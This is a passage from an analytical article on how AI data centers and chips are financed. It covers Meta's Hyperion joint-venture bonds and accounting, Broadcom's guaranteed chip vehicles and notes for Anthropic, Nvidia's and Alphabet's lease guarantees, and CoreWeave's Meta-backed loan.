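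If each renewal lasts four years, Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee covers all of those exits. If Meta takes the final renewal, it owes rent until 2049, when the bonds mature. According to MTS, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan has said that the guarantee stays larger than the outstanding debt throughout.

Bondholders can therefore expect money from Meta whether it stays or leaves, unless it leaves and the campus is valuable enough to repay them. Holding these bonds is close to owning a Meta bond. S&P's A+ rating reflects Meta's backing, according to Fortune, and is one step below S&P's rating for Meta itself, which MTS reports as AA−. The guarantee had fueled a bidding war among lenders by September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

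Meta's obligations still differ from those of a bond issuer, which owes fixed sums on fixed dates. Meta's rent depends on the campus being finished, and its guarantee depends on conditions that neither the announcement nor the quarterly report lists. Beignet also owns only 80 percent of the venture. Its share of $3.1 billion in rent would be about $2.5 billion, barely more than the bond payments estimated above. Its share of a $28 billion guarantee payment would be $22.4 billion, less than the bonds' face value. Bondholders would be safer if the venture had to pay Beignet before Meta, but Meta's two documents do not explain how the venture divides its money.

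Meta says the arrangement gives it flexibility as AI markets and technology develop. The flexibility is most valuable if Meta wants to leave while other companies still want the campus, because leaving would then cost it little. If demand for data centers collapses, Meta may want to leave just when the guarantee would cost it the most.

### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

At the end of March 2026, Meta valued its stake in the venture at $2.37 billion and reported a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion. The maximum includes the stake, the rent for the initial terms, the full guarantee threshold and Meta's future construction contributions, which work out to roughly $3.3 billion. Meta would lose the whole amount only in an extreme case, such as if it paid four years' rent and then left a worthless campus, and even then it would have had the use of the buildings in return for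 the rent.

Meta clearly meets one part of the consolidation test, exposure to significant losses. Its case against consolidating the venture rests on the other part, power over the activities that most affect the venture's results. Meta concluded that these activities are decisions about remarketing the campus, including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual properties, and that it does not control them. It gave less weight to construction and property management, which it does carry out.

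Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion and gave the accounts an unqualified opinion. It also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label auditors must give to material matters requiring especially difficult judgment. EY found it "especially challenging" to audit Meta's view of which activities matter most and who directs them, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital-markets magazine.

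The column treats EY's "critical audit matter" label as a sign that the accounting was a borderline call, and newspapers called it a red flag. But EY did not say the accounting was wrong, and a critical audit matter does not qualify the auditor's opinion. *Beyond the hype*, in the accounting newsletter Deep Quarry, criticizes some social media posts for exaggerating the news further.

The criticism of Meta's reasoning is more substantial than the objections to the label. Meta knows how to run AI data centers and Blue Owl is a financier, as Slashdot's summary points out, so the venture's success will depend heavily on Meta's decisions and expertise. Remarketing also matters only if Meta leaves. If it stays for the full 20 years, nobody will need to find another tenant before the bonds mature.

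In Meta's defense, knowing how to run a data center doesn't give it power over the venture's profits. While the leases last, Meta owes the agreed rent however well it uses the buildings. The owners' gains and losses depend much more on what the campus is worth after Meta leaves, so whoever chooses the next tenant or buyer has real power over them.

The guarantee weakens this defense, because Meta has promised to cover the loss if the campus is worth less than the threshold. Remarketing therefore affects the venture's profits most when the campus's value is above the threshold. Meta says it took expected guarantee payments into account, but does not say in its quarterly report how much weight it gave them. The conclusion is defensible under the rules, though another auditor could reasonably have rejected it.

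Consolidation might change Meta's reported debt less than the argument implies. Meta would add the campus to its assets and show Blue Owl's 80 percent as an outside owner's stake. The bonds are Beignet's debt, so Meta would include them in its reported debt only if it also had to consolidate Beignet.

### The dispute over the lease term

Critics also object to how Meta accounts for the leases. To count only the first four years of rent, Meta has to conclude that it is not "reasonably certain" to renew, although it is building the campus for its own use. MTS calls the short term an accounting fiction. At a discount rate of 6 percent, four years' rent would be a liability of about $10.7 billion in 2029, and 20 years at the same rent would be about $35 billion.

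Meta also records no liability for the guarantee, because it judges that a payment is not probable. This judgment and the judgment that renewal is not reasonably certain can both be correct, because accountants assess each possibility separately. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Meta renews and a 40 percent chance that it leaves and has to pay. Renewal is then not reasonably certain and a guarantee payment is not probable, so Meta records neither the later rent nor the guarantee, even though in this example it is sure to owe one or the other. The bondholders lent against both possibilities together.

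The guarantee also raises a question about whether these are operating leases, as Meta describes them. The whole guarantee normally counts toward the 90 percent test for a finance lease. A $25 billion guarantee that could fall due after four years has a present value of about $20 billion. Adding the rent brings the total to $30.5 billion, well above the campus's $27 billion development cost. To stay below 90 percent on these rough figures, the finished campus would have to be worth about $34 billion, or the conditions on the guarantee would have to exclude part of it from the test. Meta's quarterly report does not include the calculation.

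### Bond prices, Meta's finances and the El Paso deal

Beignet sold the bonds at face value in mid-October 2025, and within about a week they were trading above 110 cents on the dollar. The Real Deal, citing Bloomberg, put PIMCO's paper profit at roughly $2 billion and reported that PIMCO had already sold more than $1 billion of the bonds. If Beignet repays in equal annual payments from 2029, a buyer at 110 cents earns a yield of about 5.6 percent, compared with 6.6 percent at face value. Beignet had evidently offered more interest than it needed to, and Meta probably pays much of the extra interest through its rent. IFR's columnist notes that the financing cost more than Meta's ordinary bonds and argues that Meta did not have enough debt to need such a complicated deal.

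Meta sold $25 billion of its own bonds in April 2026, and investors demanded higher risk premiums on nearly all of them than in its October sale, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders peaked at $96 billion, down from about $125 billion in October. Beignet's bonds depend on Meta's ability to pay, so investors' worries about Meta would tend to lower the price of those bonds too.

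Meta's obligations have also grown much faster than its sales. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26 percent from a year earlier, while operating income fell 37 percent to $13.0 billion. Its non-cancelable commitments, excluding leases that had not begun, were $237.7 billion in March. By the end of September, Meta reported $454.5 billion of non-cancelable commitments, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Meta plans to appeal the New Mexico penalty, which is almost as large as the Hyperion guarantee. Meta could probably still afford to honor the guarantee, but it has many more claims on its cash than when Beignet sold the bonds.

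IFR's columnist doubted that other companies could rely on a structure that needed such a close accounting judgment. Meta used it again in July 2026, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that BlackRock's funds would own 80 percent and that the leases would again have four-year initial terms. The guarantee threshold starts at about $13 billion, slightly above the $12.5 billion of debt. Hyperion's threshold also starts slightly above Beignet's debt.

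El Paso's debt exceeds the outside investor's share of development costs by about 12 percent, compared with 26 percent for Hyperion. The El Paso campus should begin opening in 2028, about two years after the financing, while Hyperion's lenders have to wait more than three years for rent, so El Paso has less interest to cover during construction. However, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (Prior, 2026) reported that the El Paso vehicle would have to pay more to borrow than Hyperion's.

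## The vehicles that buy Broadcom chips for Anthropic

Three large financing arrangements from 2026 center on Broadcom and Anthropic. One vehicle can borrow $34.5 billion to buy chips, and another has a $63 billion financing package. Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent. Hyperion's bondholders rely on Meta, whereas the lenders behind Anthropic's chips have a younger company as their tenant and collateral that ages much faster than a building, and Broadcom supports most of the debt.

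### The capacity Anthropic agreed to rent

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for TPU capacity starting in 2027, which it called its most significant computing commitment so far (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of the new capacity through Broadcom, according to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

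Anthropic's five-year TPU lease commits it to pay $125.2 billion, an average of about $25 billion a year. Its annualized revenue was more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, so an average year's rent would equal more than half of that. The quarterly payments would average about $6.3 billion, but they will probably start lower and rise as equipment arrives. Anthropic filed the lease with its prospectus but blacked out commercial terms. The details withheld from the exhibits include the price of each pod of chips, according to Rijo, so outsiders cannot work out how many chips the $125.2 billion pays for.

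Broadcom has a strong reason to help its customers finance their chip purchases. It expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year and $230 billion in 2028, and Anthropic should become its largest computing customer in 2027, KSL reported. Broadcom's total revenue for the six months to May 3, 2026, was $41.5 billion. It can reach its targets only if a few AI companies can pay for chips on a scale none has managed before.

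### The $35 billion vehicle

On June 9, 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced a financing platform called the AI XPV Platform. Its first deal pays for more than one gigawatt of equipment, which Anthropic would begin installing in Fluidstack's data centers in mid-2026, according to Apollo. If later gigawatts cost about as much as the first, the platform would need around $700 billion to reach its target of 20 gigawatts. Apollo's affiliate Atlas SP owns the vehicle used in the first deal. Epoch AI also calls this vehicle the AI XPV Platform.

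Broadcom was much less open about its own part in the deal. A week after the June announcement, Campbell and Pau pointed out in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* that it hadn't spelled out Broadcom's role. Broadcom disclosed the arrangement in a note at the end of the quarterly accounts in its *Form 10-Q* (2026). On June 8, it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy racks of AI chips and the related leases to a customer. It also agreed to back the customer's lease payments, up to $29 billion. Broadcom named neither the investor nor the customer, but the date and the amount match the Anthropic deal.

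The words "take on" suggest that the purchase and lease agreements already existed and that the vehicle took them over. Sources also describe the sale differently. capefearadvisors lists Google as the seller of the chips and Broadcom as their designer, while Broadcom's note mentions only racks based on chips that Broadcom designed.

The vehicle raised its money in four parts:

| Part | Amount | Annual interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom support |
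|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Senior | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Senior | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | Junior | No |
| Equity | About $0.8 billion | None; receives what is left | Last | No |

The notes come to $34.5 billion, and the equity brings the total to about $35.3 billion. Apollo and Blackstone had marketed a slightly larger deal, with $25 billion of A2 notes, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Apollo's funds led the lenders, which included Blackstone and several global banks.

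### How the vehicle borrows and repays

The lenders will release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages averaging $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

Because the vehicle borrows in stages as the racks arrive, it would owe only about a quarter of the planned debt if Anthropic defaulted after a quarter of the racks had arrived. It also avoids paying interest on money it cannot yet use.

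Broadcom refers to the customer's lease obligations "over 5-year terms", in the plural, so each batch of racks may have its own five-year lease. If so, the first leases would end in 2031 and the last in 2032.

The debt should fall fairly quickly once all the racks are in place. If the vehicle repaid the full $30 billion of senior debt, at 5.75 percent interest, in five equal annual payments, it would owe $24.7 billion after one year, $19.0 billion after two, $13.0 billion after three and $6.7 billion after four. A slower schedule would leave the lenders relying on the resale value of five-year-old chips.

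### What the interest rates say about Anthropic's credit

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes. B investors have no promise from Broadcom, so they depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to investors, because part of the gap pays B investors for ranking behind the senior investors. On $24 billion of A2 notes, that is up to $660 million of interest a year.

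The gap also shows roughly how risky investors thought Anthropic was. To break even on credit risk, a lender needs extra interest equal to the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan it would lose. If B investors expected to lose 70 percent of their money in a default, about the same as in the earlier invented example, 2.75 points would cover a default risk of nearly 4 percent a year, or about 18 percent over five years. They probably thought a default was less likely than that, because part of the extra interest pays them for holding notes that are hard to sell.

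Even the supported notes cost more than Broadcom's existing debt, on which it paid interest of about 4.5 percent a year in the first half of its fiscal year, excluding the cost of retiring some debt early. Much of that debt dates from when rates were lower, and its market value of $62.5 billion was below the $66.7 billion Broadcom owed, so new Broadcom bonds would have cost more than 4.5 percent. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects the complexity of the A2 notes and the conditions on Broadcom's support. The A1 notes also have that support but, unless Treasury yields were close to 5 percent, paid less than the A2 notes, so investors were evidently considering more than the guarantee when they priced the notes.

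Epoch AI concludes from the financing of Anthropic's chips and data centers that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. It emphasizes how small Anthropic's revenue was when the company announced its infrastructure plan in November 2025. But revenue had grown more than fivefold by the time the vehicle closed its deal in June, so the notes are weak evidence that investors would lend this much to a company with $9 billion of sales. Broadcom also supported all but $4.5 billion of the debt, so the deal is better evidence that an AI lab can finance chips when a large supplier takes most of the lenders' risk.

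### Why Broadcom's limit is $29 billion

Broadcom's maximum exposure is $1 billion less than the senior notes it supports. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Broadcom says its exposure grows as the racks are installed and shrinks as the customer pays, and Anthropic will have been paying for the first racks for about a year by the time the last ones arrive.

The vehicle can issue $30 billion of senior notes without ever owing the full amount at once, because Anthropic's rent can start repaying the early stages of debt before the lenders release the last. If the lenders release the debt in 16 equal stages over 14 months, and monthly rent starts repaying each stage immediately over five years, the rent would have repaid about $3 billion by the final stage. The senior debt would then peak at around $27 billion. If repayment of each stage started six months later, the peak would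 be about $29 billion.

The $30 billion is the face value of the notes that the vehicle sells to investors, while the $29 billion is a limit on what Broadcom could owe if Anthropic failed to pay its rent, before Broadcom recovers anything by taking over the lease or selling the racks. Broadcom did not publish how it calculated this limit. If the full $30 billion were somehow outstanding and the racks were worthless, the senior investors would be short by $1 billion, or about 3 percent of their claim.

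### The $63 billion vehicle

*Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Broadcom was seeking a much larger sum. It was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone on more than $60 billion of debt to finance chips for Anthropic and other customers. The deal announced on October 26 was for Anthropic alone. Three banks had taken on the largest part, and Apollo was not among the lead lenders.

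Broadcom supports the $43.5 billion of senior debt in the $63 billion vehicle, but not the remaining $19.5 billion, or 31 percent of the financing. In the $35 billion vehicle, the unsupported notes and equity come to $5.3 billion, or 15 percent. Investors in the larger vehicle therefore have almost four times as much money directly at risk on Anthropic and its chips.

This could mean that investors had become more confident in Anthropic between June and October, or that Broadcom was rationing its guarantees. The interest rates would help show which, but the lead lenders did not announce them. A junior rate close to June's 8.5 percent would suggest growing confidence, while a much higher one would suggest that Broadcom had left lenders with more risk than they wanted.

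Broadcom's announcement described Blackstone as the only provider of "the committed portion of the second lien financing", which suggests that some of this junior debt did not yet have a committed lender. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild & Co, told Reuters in early October that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue to support it.

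Broadcom also changed how it described its support, from backing Anthropic's lease payments in June to promising the vehicle "residual value support" in October. Backing lease payments could require Broadcom to act when Anthropic misses its rent, while residual value support normally depends on what the equipment is worth, so lenders might have to sell or value the racks before they could collect. But the labels are not a reliable guide to the contracts. Augment also used "residual-value support" for the June deal, and Reuters described the October promise as effectively a significant guarantee.

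On October 27 Broadcom filed an 8-K, the form US companies use to report major events promptly. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes that Broadcom filed it under the item for new direct debts and obligations from off-balance-sheet arrangements. Broadcom was therefore reporting its own obligation, even though the vehicle is the borrower.

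The vehicle has probably not yet used most of the $63 billion committed to it. Deliveries start in 2027, and its debt will build up from then if lenders release money as equipment arrives, as they do for the $35 billion vehicle. The October announcement includes neither a drawdown schedule nor the name of the vehicle's owner. At June's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts of equipment, roughly half of the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic expects through Broadcom.

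### The $42 billion loan to Anthropic

Broadcom's $42 billion loan commitment is separate from the $43.5 billion of senior debt in the $63 billion vehicle, though the similar amounts make them easy to confuse. Broadcom is the lender on the loan and the guarantor of the vehicle's debt.

The two companies' note agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, before either vehicle's deal. If Anthropic covered a $1 billion quarterly equipment fee with a note at the normal interest rate of 9 percent, it would owe $1.56 billion after five years, with the interest added to the balance. A note issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement carries 13 percent interest, according to Rijo, and would grow to $1.90 billion over the same time.

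Lenders usually accept lower interest on notes they can convert into shares, because the right to convert is worth more if the share price rises. Broadcom can convert its notes into Anthropic shares but still earns 9 percent, slightly more than the 8.5 percent on the $35 billion vehicle's B notes. B investors have a claim on the racks and receive regular payments from the rent, while Broadcom has to wait for its money. Anthropic has withheld several conversion prices from its published financing agreements, so it is harder for shareholders to estimate how much new shares could dilute their stakes.

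Broadcom can also name a financing partner. The reports don't fully explain the partner's role, but the most obvious one would be supplying cash. If another investor bought the notes, Broadcom could receive its equipment fees in cash, and the investor would take on the risk that Anthropic doesn't repay. Without a partner, Broadcom delivers equipment in exchange for Anthropic's promises to pay.

Anthropic has also had to provide some protection. In April 2026 it put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances, KSL reported. The account works somewhat like a tenant's security deposit, because Anthropic cannot freely spend the money in it. The deposit reduces how much the loan helps Anthropic, particularly if Broadcom can demand more cash when Anthropic is short of it.

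Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before completing its stock-market listing. Its shares began trading on November 19, and the TPU capacity it is renting through Broadcom doesn't start arriving until 2027, so it has probably not issued any notes yet. The $42 billion is a limit on future borrowing and doesn't belong in a total of Anthropic's current debt.

### How the loan, the vehicles and the lease fit together

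| Arrangement | Who owes the money | Who provides it | Broadcom's role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion vehicle | The vehicle | Apollo, Blackstone and global banks | Guarantor, up to $29 billion | Buys racks for delivery from mid-2026 |
| $63 billion vehicle | The vehicle | Blackstone and lenders arranged by three banks | Guarantor, for about $43.5 billion | Buys chips and networking for delivery from 2027 |
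| $42 billion loan | Anthropic | Broadcom or its financing partner | Lender | Covers equipment fees owed to Broadcom |
| $125.2 billion lease | Anthropic, as rent | Nobody; the lease is not a loan | Receives the fees, at least at first | Gives Anthropic TPU capacity for five years |

Adding these amounts could count the same chips three times: as the vehicle's debt, as the rent that repays it, and as a note that replaces the rent.

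The $125.2 billion lease is most likely part of the agreement for capacity from 2027. Broadcom's notes could pay for part of this lease, but they can cover only fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom. The $35 billion vehicle has its own leases with Anthropic for equipment arriving earlier, and the rent on those leases is probably a separate obligation.

Broadcom describes the $63 billion vehicle's financing as part of the same capacity agreement, but the October announcement mentions neither the $125.2 billion lease nor the $42 billion loan, so it is unclear how the three are related. In the June deal, Broadcom found an investor to take over existing purchase and lease agreements, and it may be doing the same with part of the $125.2 billion lease. Anthropic would then owe some of that rent to the vehicle instead of to Broadcom, and its total rent would not increase.

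A rough calculation shows this is possible. Suppose the $63 billion vehicle pays June's rates, with $43.5 billion of senior debt at 5.75 percent and the other $19.5 billion treated as junior debt at 8.5 percent. Repaying everything in five equal annual payments would take about $76 billion of rent. That would leave about $49 billion of the $125.2 billion lease, enough for Anthropic to use the full $42 billion of notes on equipment that Broadcom still owned. The totals fit well but don't prove that the companies designed the deals this way. If the vehicle's lease is on top of the $125.2 billion, Anthropic has promised to pay considerably more.

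At the beginning of May, Broadcom reported $164.6 billion of contracted revenue still to come, including revenue from a new long-term contract for custom AI chips. It did not name the customer or explain how a later sale to a vehicle would affect the contract.

The largest uncertainty is whether the notes can help pay rent on chips that a vehicle owns. The vehicle needs cash to repay its lenders, and a note gives it none. The companies could use the notes only for equipment that Broadcom keeps. Or Broadcom or its financing partner could pay the vehicle in cash and accept Anthropic's notes in exchange. If Broadcom did this, it would be lending Anthropic the rent money used to repay debt that Broadcom has guaranteed. Anthropic could then appear to be paying its rent on time while Broadcom was supplying the cash.

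## Vehicles and guarantees for OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave

Broadcom's credit backs most of the money lent to Anthropic's chip vehicles. In other AI financings, lenders rely on Nvidia, Alphabet, a large customer such as Meta, or the tenant alone. Few lenders want to rely only on the chips. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, most banks still understand little about what AI computing costs and earns, so they look for an investment-grade company that has promised to buy the computing or cover a shortfall.

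### Nvidia's $500 billion program

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced plans for chip-financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The companies hope to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. The plans rested on memoranda of understanding, according to China Daily's *Nvidia funding plan raising some eyebrows* (2026), and later that month Nvidia still described them as "subject to definitive agreements". The $500 billion is a fundraising target with no fixed date, so it doesn't belong in a total of what vehicles have borrowed.

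Nvidia's guarantee that leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their original value is also much weaker than Broadcom's support for Anthropic's senior lenders. For example, a vehicle that borrowed $8 billion at 7 percent to buy $10 billion of chips, and repaid the loan in five equal annual payments, would owe $5.1 billion after two years, $3.5 billion after three and $1.8 billion after four. Nvidia's guarantee would stay at $2.5 billion. If the tenant defaulted after two years, the guarantee would cover less than half of the debt. It would cover all of the debt only after the fourth payment, so for most of the loan's life the lenders would rely on the tenant and the market for used chips.

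Lenders who doubt the resale price will lend less against each chip or ask Nvidia for a larger guarantee. By October, banks and investors seemed to value the chips and the infrastructure around them below Nvidia's estimate, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

Analysts disagreed about whether the program would reduce Nvidia's risk. Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw it as a move away from financing customers, while traders at Wells Fargo expected Nvidia to remain involved, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). A week after the announcement, Nvidia signed a guarantee about 30 times as large as all its earlier ones combined, which favors the traders' view.

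### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

That guarantee supports OpenAI's leases at PORTS-Pike, a campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus and rent it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will be the exclusive supplier of the campus's computing equipment, with limited exceptions. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and OpenAI is already a shareholder, so the guarantor and the tenant will both own part of the landlord.

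Press reports in July had described talks on a far larger guarantee, of $250 billion. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, also mentioned a separate $350 billion of chip financing. The Wall Street Journal reported on August 14 that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion, and the companies signed a deal three days later that capped it at $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

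Most of the reduction comes from Nvidia supporting only the first phase, which has 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts. A proportional share of $250 billion would have been about $133 billion. Nvidia has an option to support the rest, which would bring its total commitment to almost $200 billion at the same rate per gigawatt. The signed guarantee covers land, power and buildings, but not the chips, which someone else would have to finance.

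Nvidia's guarantee depends on both OpenAI's solvency and the value of the campus. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI fails to pay rent or defaults because it is insolvent, so it would owe nothing if the campus lost half its value while OpenAI kept paying. After a default, Nvidia owes roughly the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a buyer, according to the passages of Nvidia's 8-K quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Journalists have described the guarantee in opposite ways. State of AI's headline has Nvidia guaranteeing OpenAI's rent, whereas Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, calls it a promise about the buildings rather than the tenant.

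The size of the cap also suggests that the guarantee covers more than the cost of the buildings. By Cleary Gottlieb's estimates, 4.25 gigawatts of data-center shells would cost about $34 billion to $60 billion. Nvidia (2026) says in its quarterly report that its guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments. Over 20 years, those payments would include SB Energy's interest costs and profit.

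Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease begins, after SB Energy meets the conditions for putting the building into service. The maximum guaranteed amount rises as each of nine data centers opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Construction lenders therefore rely on SB Energy to finish the work, unless SoftBank or another company gives a separate guarantee.

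Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are underway, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The lease date is a much stricter condition for a lender, because a project can have all four underway and still be years from opening.

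Nvidia's obligations can also end before the 20 years are over if OpenAI ends a lease under the lease's own terms, so a lender has to check OpenAI's exit rights. They also end if OpenAI achieves a "satisfactory credit rating". State of AI describes the guarantee as a substitute for a rating OpenAI does not have. If OpenAI earned the rating and later lost it, a lender with a 20-year loan would have neither the rating nor the guarantee to rely on, unless the agreements reinstate the guarantee.

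OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out. This promise would be worth a great deal to Nvidia if OpenAI withheld rent while it still had money, for instance in a dispute with SB Energy. State of AI considers the promise nearly worthless, since Nvidia would be asking for money from a company that had just failed to pay its rent. That reasoning is fair if OpenAI goes bankrupt, because Nvidia would then join its other creditors.

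Nvidia can easily afford the guarantee at present. Its results show that it earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, so the full $105 billion equals about five months' profit. But those profits depend partly on the same customers. Kress expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, Fortune reported in August. Nvidia had also committed $279 billion to suppliers and production capacity by late July, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, and it would still owe that money if demand fell.

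### Nvidia's promises to smaller cloud companies

Nvidia also guarantees data-center leases for smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds. In July it could have owed at most $3.5 billion on these guarantees, according to Kress's commentary on the results, quoted by Jon Peddie Research. By October 25 it could have owed at most $118 billion on all its guarantees for partners, but it had made no payments, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Without the $105 billion for Ohio, the October total was $13 billion. If the July and October figures cover the same kinds of guarantee, Nvidia's exposure outside Ohio almost quadrupled in three months.

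Under a newer arrangement, Nvidia acts as a customer of last resort. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent some of the resulting capacity, typically for six years. The cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above a set threshold. If Nvidia commits to $2 billion a year and outside customers pay $3 billion, Nvidia rents nothing and collects part of the extra $1 billion. If the outside customers disappear, Nvidia owes the $2 billion and receives computing capacity it may not need.

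These commitments came to $36 billion in July. Kress told analysts, "We're not making loans," and said that independent lenders assess each deal on its merits. The lenders do supply the cash, but by her own account Nvidia's commitment is what satisfies them. They rely on Nvidia almost as much as if it had guaranteed the loans. Investors who look only at the $118 billion of guarantees will miss this exposure, because Nvidia reports it as a commitment to buy cloud services.

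At some sites, Nvidia has itself signed data-center leases of about 15 years, which start in its 2028 and 2029 fiscal years. It expects to pass them on to other companies, but until it does, it is the tenant and owes the rent.

### Broadcom's plan for OpenAI

Broadcom has reportedly planned to raise about $30 billion for OpenAI's chips, in addition to its deals for Anthropic. Like the July talks about Ohio, this plan is not a signed guarantee. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips by the end of 2029. The $30 billion would pay for less than a tenth of that capacity at the price of Anthropic's first vehicle, about $35 billion per gigawatt.

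The risk to lenders depends largely on how much of the debt Broadcom guarantees, as well as the amount borrowed. If Broadcom supported most of the debt, as it did for Anthropic in June, lenders could treat the loan mainly as a claim on Broadcom. With a smaller guarantee, they would need to judge whether OpenAI can pay rent both in Ohio and on its Broadcom chips.

### Alphabet's guarantees of other companies' rent

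Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used its credit to help smaller companies rent data centers. One of the first deals was at Lake Mariner in New York, where the developer TeraWulf owns the buildings and Fluidstack is the tenant. TeraWulf said in August 2025 that Google would back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations and receive the right to buy TeraWulf shares, which would bring Google's stake in TeraWulf to about 14 percent.

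TeraWulf's bondholders depend indirectly on Anthropic, which uses the computing. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays TeraWulf's project company, which pays the bondholders. Google has guaranteed Fluidstack's payments but not Anthropic's. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack might be unable to pay either, and Google would have to pay under its guarantee. The default would also affect Alphabet because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with TPUs.

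Even with Google's support, TeraWulf borrowed at a higher interest rate than Google would have paid. A TeraWulf subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds for the site in October 2025 at 7.75 percent. The bondholders still depended on TeraWulf to finish the buildings, and Google's promise about rent was of little use to them before the rent was due.

By June 2026, Alphabet had reportedly guaranteed $43.8 billion of lease payments on data centers owned by others, which is what it would owe if every tenant defaulted and it found no replacements. The related liability on its balance sheet was about $815 million, a figure that starts from the guarantees' fair value.

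The liability is about 1.9 percent of the maximum. If we ignore interest and the guarantor's profit, that is consistent with a 4 percent chance of default over the life of the guarantees and a loss, in a default, of slightly less than half the guaranteed rent. Neither assumption is absurd for a single building. But a fall in demand for AI computing could hurt many of these tenants at once and make replacement tenants scarce. Alphabet's losses would then be many times $815 million.

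### CoreWeave's loans against a Meta contract

CoreWeave borrows at lower rates when its loans are backed by a contract with a more creditworthy company. In March 2026 it arranged an $8.5 billion loan facility secured by chips and a contract with Meta. Moody's rated the facility A3, well inside investment grade, and the fixed-rate part cost about 5.9 percent. CoreWeave had paid 9 percent or more on the unsecured bonds it sold in 2025. On $8.5 billion, a difference of 3.1 percentage points would save about $260 million a year before any repayments. Meta's credit explains only part of the difference, because the facility's lenders also have first claim on the chips, which CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders lack.

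Under an order that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, Meta agreed to pay it up to about $14.2 billion for computing through 2031. In a loan like this facility, a CoreWeave subsidiary owns the chips, borrows the money and pledges its right to the customer's payments. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can have those payments sent to them and can take the chips, but they have no claim on Meta for the unpaid loan itself.

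Meta's payments also depend on CoreWeave's performance. Even under a take-or-pay contract, a customer doesn't normally have to pay for capacity the supplier never delivered, and it can usually cancel after a long enough delay or a serious breach. If Meta canceled, the lenders would own chips without a customer, however strong Meta's finances were.

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data center. Lenders can limit their exposure to such delays by releasing money only as equipment arrives and by securing the right to bring in another operator. A new operator would still have to obtain power and space for the machines and meet Meta's standards before Meta had to pay.

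The loan is on CoreWeave's balance sheet rather than Meta's because CoreWeave controls the subsidiary that borrowed the money. Hyperion's bondholders have a stronger claim on Meta, which will lease the campus and has guaranteed part of its value. Neither commitment depends on an outside cloud company keeping the computers running.

### The vehicle that buys chips for xAI

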